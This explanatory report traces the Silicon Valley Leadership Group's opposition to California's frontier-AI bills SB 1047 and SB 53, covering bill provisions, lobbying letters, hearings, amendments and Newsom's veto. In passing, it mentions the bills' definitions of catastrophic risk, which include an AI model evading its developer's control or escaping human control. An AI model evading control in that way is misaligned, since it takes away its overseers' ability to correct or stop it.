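# The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's lobbying against California's SB 1047 and SB 53

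## What is the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and what did the two bills ask of AI developers?

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) is a business association of companies in and around Silicon Valley. In 2024 and 2025 it opposed two California bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed its narrower successor, SB 53. Several other trade groups also worked against the bills, often with similar views, so their arguments are easy to mistake for SVLG's.

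### Members, money and leadership

David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, started SVLG in 1977. He brought together 33 local leaders that summer, partly because of the energy crisis, according to Laura Wilkinson's *43 Years Later, Packard's Leadership Lessons Still Resonate*. SVLG still spends much of its time on regional business issues like this. Its *2025 Select Member Snapshot* (2026) lists its achievements for members on AI, housing near transit, a county ballot measure and planning for the electricity grid. In the AI entry, SVLG takes credit for "blocking measures that threatened innovation" without naming them. SB 53, which SVLG opposed in 2025, became law.

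Most members are technology companies, according to SVLG's *About Us*, and the rest come from finance, health care, higher education and other fields. SVLG has said it has 300 member companies. *Member Companies* lists Cisco, SAP and ServiceNow, but also Coca-Cola, Southwest Airlines and the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Members pay dues in one of four tiers, based on global revenue, regional presence and company size. In return, SVLG offers them access to public officials, a chance to shape policy, and event sponsorships, according to *Member Impact*.

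It is hard to establish which AI developers belonged to SVLG while the two bills were pending. SVLG's *Board Leadership* lists Vicki Eckert of Google on the executive board and representatives of Meta and IBM on the full board. It does not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. Neither this list nor SVLG's *Board of Directors*, an apparently older list without Google or Meta, is dated.

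The closest thing to dated evidence concerns Eckert, whom SVLG has listed as Google's representative. SVLG's tax filing for 2023 lists her as treasurer, a board post, and the group quoted her in that role in September 2025. Google may well have had a seat during both fights, but these documents do not prove it because neither names her employer. There is less evidence for Meta. SVLG billed its 2024 Annual Forum as "presented by Amazon", which points to sponsorship but does not establish membership. Even a confirmed board seat would not show that a company had written or approved SVLG's position on a particular bill.

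The group is fairly small. ProPublica's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, which draws on federal tax filings, puts its 2023 revenue at $4.06 million. About 99.5% of that came from "program services", which for a trade association would normally include dues and event income, though the summary does not split the two. SVLG spent $4.70 million that year, losing money for the fourth year in a row, and ended the year owing about $1.1 million more than it had in assets.

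The San Francisco 49ers football team then invested $1.4 million in SVLG, the largest single investment in the group's history, according to *SVLG Announces Historic $1.4 Million Investment from San Francisco 49ers* (2025). The sum is about a third of SVLG's 2023 revenue, and SVLG said that some of it would support its AI policy institute. Jed York, the chief executive of the 49ers, was SVLG's board chair at the time.

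Ahmad Thomas has been SVLG's chief executive since 2020 and speaks for it in most of its public statements. His pay was $645,000, according to the 2023 filing. York's term as chair was due to run through 2025. In September 2026, SVLG named Tarkan Maner, president of the software company Nutanix, as chair.

### Its work on AI

SVLG set up the Institute for California AI Policy in December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. SVLG's *Institute for CA AI Policy* describes the aim as becoming the "unified voice" of the technology economy on AI in Sacramento, the state capital. In January 2024, SVLG (2024) announced a program that included members-only meetings with legislators who wrote AI bills and a day for companies to show their technology to officials. The institute seems to have had no dedicated staff then. *SVLG Names Ruby (Mengyu) Han as Inaugural Hire* (2025) dates its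 first appointment to September 8, 2025, as the legislature was finishing its work on SB 53.

By 2026 SVLG's AI work extended well beyond frontier models. In April it announced a task force on "physical AI", which covers robotics, autonomous vehicles and smart manufacturing. In May it added one on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence, and said it would engage in Sacramento before new capabilities "reach the legislative floor". It also launched a coalition on data centers and electricity supply. CalMatters' *Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, a profile in its database of California politics, lists the group as opposing SB 947 and AB 1018, on automated decision systems; SB 951, on notice to workers displaced by technology; and SB 1246, on autonomous vehicles. The profile also lists bills SVLG supported, including SB 895, a bond measure for scientific and health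 research.

SB 1074, one of the bills SVLG opposed in 2026, is easily confused with SB 1047 but unrelated to it. SB 1074 would restrict how the largest technology platforms run their integrated tools and acquire startups. *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on SB 1074* attacks that bill, so quotations about it are not evidence of what SVLG thought about frontier models.

### How a position gets onto the record

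An organization can put its view of a California bill on the record by writing to the committee that will hear the bill or by sending someone to speak at the hearing. Committees usually give two main witnesses on each side a few minutes to make an argument. Later speakers give only their name, affiliation and position. Before the hearing, legislative staff write a committee analysis that explains the bill and sets out arguments for and against it, often by quoting letters. The analysis also lists the bill's supporters and its opponents, who are known as the registered opposition.

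A group's name on the list is good evidence of its position but not of its reasons, which have to come from a letter, a statement or a witness's testimony. The lists can also be out of date. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. Searching for a group by name can also miss records. CalMatters, which compiles positions from testimony and written submissions, had to link five versions of SVLG's name, including "Silicone Valley Leadership Group".

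A group that opposes a bill "unless amended" offers to drop its opposition in return for stated changes. A group that simply opposes a bill makes no such formal offer, though it may still negotiate in private. The committee's September analysis of SB 53 lists SVLG and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as opposed. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless amended, and staff quoted a joint letter from those three groups. SVLG may have made similar arguments, but they can't be inferred from the letter because SVLG wasn't part of it.

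### What SB 1047 would have required

Both bills identified frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. They set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or a hundred trillion trillion steps of computer arithmetic. Computing power is a stand-in for danger because nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, but its developer should know roughly how much arithmetic the training will take. The stand-in can become outdated because, as the committee's staff pointed out, more efficient training may reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

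The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed added a cost test, so it applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered modified versions of those models if the further training was large and expensive enough.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, summarizes the main duties in SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier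 Models would have had an oversight role.

Because of the prohibition on unreasonable risk, a developer could have written, published and followed a protocol and still faced a dispute with the state over whether its model was safe enough to release. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. The bill would also have protected employees, including those of contractors, who reported violations or unreasonable risks to the state.

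### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and replaces the cost test with two tiers of company. Any company that trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". One that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply to that group.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few causes of harm,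 such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The law does not set a standard that the framework has to meet. The committee's staff described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. However, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty. How effective this enforcement is depends on how demanding a framework each company chooses to write.

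Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office keeps these confidential.

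A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is fairly narrow. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

Whistleblower protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, but not contractors. These employees can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

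Both bills also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, to help universities that cannot afford as much computing power as large companies. If the legislature provides the money, SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, but not to build it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
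| Safety plan | Protocol before training, with reasonable safeguards before release | Published framework, with content largely up to the developer |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Mandatory | Not mandatory |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
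| Whistleblower protection | Employees, including those of contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planning consortium | Planning consortium |

Few of SVLG's members would have had direct duties under either bill, because hospitals, banks, airlines and most software companies do not train models on this scale. If Google and Meta were members at the time, they are the most likely exceptions. For nearly all the other members, the case against the bills had to rest on indirect effects, such as how the rules might affect the models they use or investment in the region.

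## How and why did the group oppose SB 1047?

SVLG joined a campaign that other trade groups had already started. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. On March 26, the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), sent senators a letter opposing the bill on behalf of itself and seven other organizations, which did not include SVLG. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, lists nine opponents, and SVLG is not among them either.

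SVLG had joined the coalition by May 8, when it was one of ten signatories to the coalition's letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The copy published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) names Peter Leroe-Muñoz as SVLG's representative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a June 18 hearing, also lists SVLG among the registered opposition. An earlier analysis may list it too, because Senate staff produced four in April and May, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

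### The letter SVLG signed in May

The May letter is the most detailed case against SB 1047 that SVLG signed. Much of its text repeats the March letter word for word, so it is weaker evidence of SVLG's own thinking. But SVLG endorsed the letter's arguments by signing it, so it's fair to hold the group to them.

The signers mainly objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its high-risk uses. They thought some small models could do more harm than large ones, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would burden safe large models and miss dangerous small ones. They also expected the threshold to be obsolete within a year. When they wrote, the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, and the signers said nobody could tell what that meant in practice.

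They also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models, because they thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. This mattered most for open-source models, since anyone can download and change them and the developer loses control on release. The penalties made the problem worse. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent developing the model, not counting labor, and any later violation up to 30%. The penalties could also have included deleting the model, and developers would have had to certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury.

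The bill would also have given cloud companies duties, such as identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The signers wanted the federal government to handle these issues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required some developers to report their training and share their safety tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was working on guidelines. A new state regulator might contradict both. The signers also warned that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars and drive investment elsewhere.

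Amendments made before or at the June hearing addressed some of these complaints. They removed the vague performance test and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The committee let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the computing threshold from 2027 so that it would not become outdated.

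In a well-known argument from this period, CalChamber said the bill created a catch-22, because developers had to judge a model's safety before training it but could only test it by training it. The committee's staff quoted this with approval and removed the provision that caused the problem. The argument should not be credited to SVLG, because it appears in CalChamber's March letter and the later letter that staff quoted, but not in the one SVLG signed in May.

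### The hearings in June and July

At the June 18 hearing, Leroe-Muñoz joined a line of people stating positions and said in one sentence that SVLG was "respectfully opposed". The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) garbles his name but includes his affiliation. The two main opposition witnesses were Ronak Daylami of CalChamber and someone from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego. The committee analysis quotes CalChamber and the Chamber of Progress, but not SVLG.

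That sentence and the May letter are the only statements on SB 1047 that can be traced to Leroe-Muñoz. Neither document gives his title, and the press doesn't appear to have quoted him on the bill.

In the rest of the hearing, Wiener and the committee members discussed several arguments that SVLG had endorsed in May. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where he thought lawmakers had waited too long. The large AI companies had already promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, most recently at a summit in Seoul, and he said the bill would require little more than that.

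Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly estimated for the committee that testing took fewer than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be a single-digit percentage of the training cost. His estimate did not include legal advice, audits or the risk of being sued. METR took no position on the bill.

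Wiener thought the real objection was the risk of being sued. He argued that the bill added little to that risk, because anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary California law. Under SB 1047, he said, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation.

This made the bill sound narrower than it was. The text before the committee also let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat to public safety, and a developer that had done its evaluation could still have broken the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Wiener had a stronger answer to Daylami's warning that companies might develop AI in neighboring states. The bill applied to companies doing business in California, so a company that moved its engineers to Nevada would still have been covered unless it also gave up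 its Californian customers.

Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, was unconvinced by Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch". He said nobody else had described it to him that way, and he wanted more time to hear from the companies affected. The committee still passed the bill 8 to 0, with three members absent or not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

Two weeks later, on July 2, the bill went before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. No one spoke for SVLG, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), although about a dozen other organizations sent people to state their opposition. SVLG's absence does not show that it had changed its position.

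 SVLG asked for a veto eight weeks later.

Laura Bennett of CalChamber compared the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous car with the engine. Wiener replied that the bill required no such guarantee. He added that the law punishes reckless drivers but also makes manufacturers design for safety. The other main witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, predicted that the bill would discourage open-source work in California and leave everyone using Chinese models within a year. Wiener answered that an open-source developer would not have to shut down copies it no longer possessed, and would stop being responsible for a model once someone else had changed it enough. The committee passed the bill 9 to 1.

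### The August amendments

Lawmakers amended the bill again on July 3, August 19 and August 22. The August changes mostly favored the industry. Anthropic, an AI developer, was heavily involved in negotiating the final version, according to Fortune (2024), and eventually supported the bill.

The June version of the bill would have required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm. The August version required "reasonable care" instead, which is closer to the ordinary duty that California law already places on everyone. The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division, gave the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, responsibility for updating the definition of a covered model, and removed the criminal penalties for perjury.

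The fines also shrank over the summer, from a share of the cost of developing the model to a share of the cost of the computing power. But mandatory outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.

### The request for a veto

SVLG still opposed the bill. On August 28 it joined seven other groups in asking Newsom to veto it, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The others were the Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly's passage of the bill the same day, so the groups asked for the veto before the bill had reached the governor.

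The full letter, published by NetChoice (2024), is much shorter than the one from May. The signers no longer argued that the federal government should set the rules, and they didn't mention criminal liability. They acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith, but said the amendments could not fix its basic flaw of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. They argued that developers could not control everything their users did, and that the state could punish people who misused AI directly.

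Wiener had already agreed at the July hearing that the state should regulate harmful uses, and he pointed to other bills on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. But he objected to leaving development out of regulation altogether. The bill's text supports him on one point, since "reasonable care" does not mean complete control over users. The signers' objection also had some merit, because a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable for such a new technology.

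The groups called the harms "entirely theoretical". They wrote that nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties, and cited research finding that language models can't acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This research is weak evidence against such harms, because a model would not need to teach itself anything to help a person build a weapon. The groups quoted only the part of the bill about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the June text also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes committed by a model acting autonomously, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

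No such catastrophe had happened, and the bill's supporters did not claim otherwise. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was behind one of the bill's sponsors, told the Judiciary Committee that lawmakers had failed to address the harms of social media early and should not repeat the mistake. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether to regulate before a disaster occurred.

By contrast, the signers said, the damage to California's economy would be real. Their main example was the $100 million cost test, which relied on average market prices for cloud computing. They argued that large customers negotiate discounts and special terms, so the average would be hard to work out and developers would be at the mercy of the regulator. This criticism is reasonable for a model that costs close to $100 million, but it matters less for one that costs far more or far less. The June text also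 let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the price.

The signers also objected to the agency's power to revise the definition of a covered model. In its May letter, SVLG had complained that a fixed threshold would soon be out of date and that the legislature would have to change the law again. Lawmakers responded by letting a state body update the threshold, and in its August letter SVLG complained about the uncertainty this created. One can hold both views, since fixed and adjustable thresholds both have drawbacks, but it is hard to see what threshold would have satisfied SVLG.

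In response to concerns about smaller companies, Wiener said in the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis that the bill would create no new duties for the vast majority of AI startups or for anyone who only built applications on top of existing models. This addresses the bill's direct effects, but small companies could still be harmed indirectly, as the weather-forecasting witness had described in June, if the large model they build on gets worse, is delayed or becomes unavailable.

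The signers also wrote that the European Union had held back its technology sector with too much regulation, and that a European official had called SB 1047 essential to bringing California's AI policy into line with Europe's. They added that some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, but did not say which.

At the June hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked the opponents where SB 1047 conflicted with the European law. She said she believed the European law would require significantly more of companies. Daylami said CalChamber had not had time to compare the two since the latest amendments. Wiener said his bill did not go nearly as far as the European law. He was right about coverage, since the European threshold was 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer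 Protection. SB 1047 could still have required more for each model it covered, so the signers may have been right about particular duties, but they gave Newsom no way to check.

Their last complaint was that CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never exist. This was largely correct, since the June version required the state's technology department to create the cluster, while the final version only set up a group to plan it. *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, still described the bill as providing access to CalCompute.

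The complaint was an odd argument for a veto, though, because a veto would end the planning too. It was odder still coming from SVLG, which had signed a letter in May that cited the cost of setting up CalCompute as a reason to oppose the bill.

In late August, Senator Scott Wiener gave the industry the same public reply he had given all summer, telling KQED that the bill simply required AI companies to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who also spoke for the sponsors, said in a release from Wiener's office that the bill would promote both safety and innovation.

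### The veto

According to the law firm Covington & Burling, Newsom hinted at a veto on September 17, when he expressed concern about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers, and about the competitiveness of California's AI industry. He vetoed the bill on September 29.

SVLG welcomed the veto the next day. In *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on Veto of California AI Bill*, Thomas used the same phrase as Newsom, saying the bill would have had a chilling effect on responsible AI development. He said it could have created unnecessary burdens for companies working on medicine, disaster prevention and climate change, but he did not name a provision that would have created them.

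Thomas also said that SVLG was "fully aligned with the aims of the proposal". This is hard to reconcile with the letter SVLG had signed a month earlier. The aim of SB 1047 was to prevent catastrophes caused by AI, which SVLG had dismissed as theoretical in that letter.

Newsom and SVLG agreed that the bill could harm innovation, and they agreed on more than Thomas's short statement suggests. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Focusing on large models, he argued, could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. SVLG had endorsed similar points in May, when the coalition argued that size was a bad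 proxy for risk and that the state should concentrate on high-risk uses. Neither the August letter nor Thomas's statement repeated the point about small models.

The two sides drew different conclusions from the point that small models can also be dangerous. The coalition wanted to regulate less by size and more by use. Another possible response is to regulate more models. Newsom's message was compatible with either approach. He faulted the bill for lacking an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do, which was an argument for better evidence before the next attempt, and he asked a group of experts to help provide it.

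SVLG and Newsom differed most clearly on whether California should act at all. In May, SVLG had signed a letter saying that the issue belonged at the federal level and that the state did not need to duplicate the work. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

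Wiener criticized the veto in a statement to reporters, saying that it left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers and that Congress showed no sign of filling the gap. Thomas promised that SVLG would work with lawmakers on a "balanced approach", which it had the chance to do on Wiener's next bill.

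## How and why did the group oppose SB 53?

By mid-July 2025, SVLG opposed SB 53 outright, but it does not appear to have published its reasons. The detailed arguments against the bill come from other trade groups, and lawmakers changed the bill substantially after those groups first raised them.

### From the veto to a new bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

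The working group mainly recommended transparency, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The working group reasoned that developers know more than anyone about the risks of their models, and pointed to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that they report serious incidents. It also suggested broader whistleblower protection, because a company can take dangerous risks without breaking any law. The working group wanted outsiders to evaluate models too, since developers can only disclose what they know.

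By then, a much smaller version of SB 53 was already moving through the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, describes only two main parts, whistleblower protection at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model and planning for CalCompute. Nobody voted against it in three Senate committees, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0. On July 8, Wiener added safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting, drawing on the working group's report. The report did not endorse any bill, as SB 53's sponsors acknowledged.

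### SVLG's position

SVLG registered its opposition between April and mid-July. Senate Judiciary Committee staff had received no timely opposition before the April hearing. By July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only SVLG and the Chamber of Progress as opposed outright. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed the bill unless amended. The July 8 amendments, which turned a whistleblower bill into a safety bill, plausibly prompted SVLG's opposition, but SVLG may have registered before them.

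Neither of the committee's two analyses quotes SVLG. The group published statements by Thomas on the veto of SB 1047 and on SB 1074, but apparently not on SB 53. It is unclear whether Leroe-Muñoz, who had represented SVLG on SB 1047, commented on SB 53. A letter from SVLG may well exist. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the Senate Rules Committee gave reporters a file of letters from dozens of organizations and companies, but does not mention SVLG.

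SVLG's 2024 letters are a poor guide to why it opposed SB 53. For example, they criticized SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, which SB 53 did not include. Their objections to computing thresholds, and to letting a state body revise those thresholds, apply better to the July version of SB 53, but there is no public evidence that SVLG repeated them.

SVLG does not seem to have testified on SB 53 either. CalMatters lists no SVLG testimony on the bill from April 30, 2025 onward. It lists three people who spoke for SVLG at hearings on July 16, when the privacy committee heard SB 53, but they all spoke about other bills. According to the CalMatters transcript of the committee's second hearing, on September 11, representatives of CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress spoke against the bill, and nobody spoke for SVLG.

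By then, more groups opposed the bill. On August 12, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Newsom to oppose SB 53 and four other AI bills, and to veto them if they reached him unchanged. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents makers of business software, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 21. By September 11, both were on the list of outright opponents, along with SVLG, the Chamber of Progress and the Los Angeles County Business Federation.

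Staff had warned that some groups' listed positions might be out of date by then, and SVLG's may have been one of them. CalChamber and its two partners had written a new letter about the September 5 amendments, and the Chamber of Progress restated its opposition at the hearing. There is no similar confirmation for SVLG.

### What the other opponents argued

The Chamber of Progress thought the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical scenarios, such as a model escaping human control. It said companies could be investigated for what a model might do instead of what it had done. It also warned that detailed safety plans would burden startups and that transparency reports would expose business secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Its criticism of a $100 million threshold for computing costs was out of date, because the July 8 version used 10^26 FLOP instead.

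CalChamber's coalition was more conciliatory and specific. It listed many concerns that it said amendments could resolve. It wanted the bill to cover models based on their risk rather than their developer's size. It compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its security cameras online. The bill already let developers redact material to protect their cybersecurity, though they had to explain the redactions.

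The coalition also objected to letting the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, and to making developers report incidents involving models that others had modified. It often cited the working group's report in support. The report did warn that small companies can build risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### How the bill changed from July to September

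The privacy committee first made the bill stricter. On July 16 it added yearly outside audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million. Bloomberg Law's headline was *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Staff argued that letting developers assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams. The committee also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare startups.

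Most of the later changes favored the industry. Lawmakers amended the bill on September 2 and September 5, according to FastDemocracy. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), written for an August 20 hearing, describes a version that still included audits. Lawmakers seem to have removed them in the September 2 amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the changes since July were meant to address opposition concerns. The table compares these changes with the requests in the July letters.

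| | Mid-July version | September version | What opponents had requested in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Nothing, as the letters addressed a version without audits |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | CalChamber's coalition: focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | CalChamber's coalition: 60 days to fix a violation, and enforcement only for material failures |
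| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | CalChamber's coalition: do not define contractors as employees |
| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | CalChamber's coalition: no unchecked power for the Attorney General |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith | CalChamber's coalition: ban only intentional or reckless statements |

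The last two changes are fairly close to what the coalition had requested. As the coalition had suggested, lawmakers also let developers meet the transparency requirement through model cards, the documents many already publish with a new model.

The higher revenue threshold is a worse match. It helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which fits the Chamber of Progress's concern about smaller companies. But CalChamber's coalition had argued against any focus on large developers and complained about the $500 million threshold in its September letter. The same amendments partly addressed the coalition's objection by giving smaller frontier developers some basic disclosure duties.

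The cut in penalties also helped companies less than it might seem. In July, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger, and the maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, carried a maximum of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The September version replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million, to be adjusted for severity. CalChamber's coalition objected that a company could now be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, with no right to correct it. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for a late report, but the coalition was right that the bill no longer gave first offenders time to fix such errors.

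Lawmakers went further on contractors than the coalition had asked. In its July letter, the coalition said that calling contractors "employees" could cause legal confusion about their status, and suggested using the term "covered person" to protect both employees and contractors. The September amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection. The privacy committee's staff noted that this left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who test a model by trying to make it misbehave) without that protection.

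It isn't clear who asked for this. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance, but would not say who had requested which change. Wiener said he could not recall the details. The request may also have come from the governor's office, because Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with the administration and other interested parties.

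The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the final law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. That seems too strong. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an employee in a safety role can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if it has not yet caused harm. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger is that serious, so many lesser safety concerns are still excluded.

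### The case for the bill

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. They argued that the bill put the working group's main recommendations into law with little added burden, because large developers had already promised to do most of what it required. In a letter to Newsom on September 24, Encode (2025) and its allies also wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new, and that some of the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI.

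Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. The company preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress to agree on them. It told the committee that the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that it preferred SB 53's disclosure duties to the technical mandates in SB 1047. It also warned that without the bill, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure.

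Anthropic's support is decent evidence that a large developer could operate under the bill, since Anthropic would have to follow it. It is weaker evidence that every company could comply easily, because a company that already publishes safety plans would have to change less than a competitor that does not.

At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how lawmakers could know the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that a disaster caused by an unregulated model would provoke a much harsher reaction. When Dixon also asked why the large technology platforms had not taken a position, Wiener said he could not speak for them. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1, according to CalMatters, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

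SVLG does not appear to have published a reaction. A year earlier, it had welcomed the veto of SB 1047 within a day.

### Was training compute a poor measure of risk?

In July 2025, CalChamber's coalition argued that training compute is a poor indicator of what a model can do and that the 10^26 threshold would soon be obsolete. SVLG had endorsed similar criticisms in its May 2024 letter on SB 1047, but the 2025 criticisms came from CalChamber and its partners.

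The working group partly agreed with the coalition. The coalition quoted the working group's view that compute thresholds might work best as an easy first filter to identify developers that deserve closer scrutiny. But it left out the working group's point that compute might still be the most attractive of the measures based on cost, because the alternatives are hard to compare between developers.

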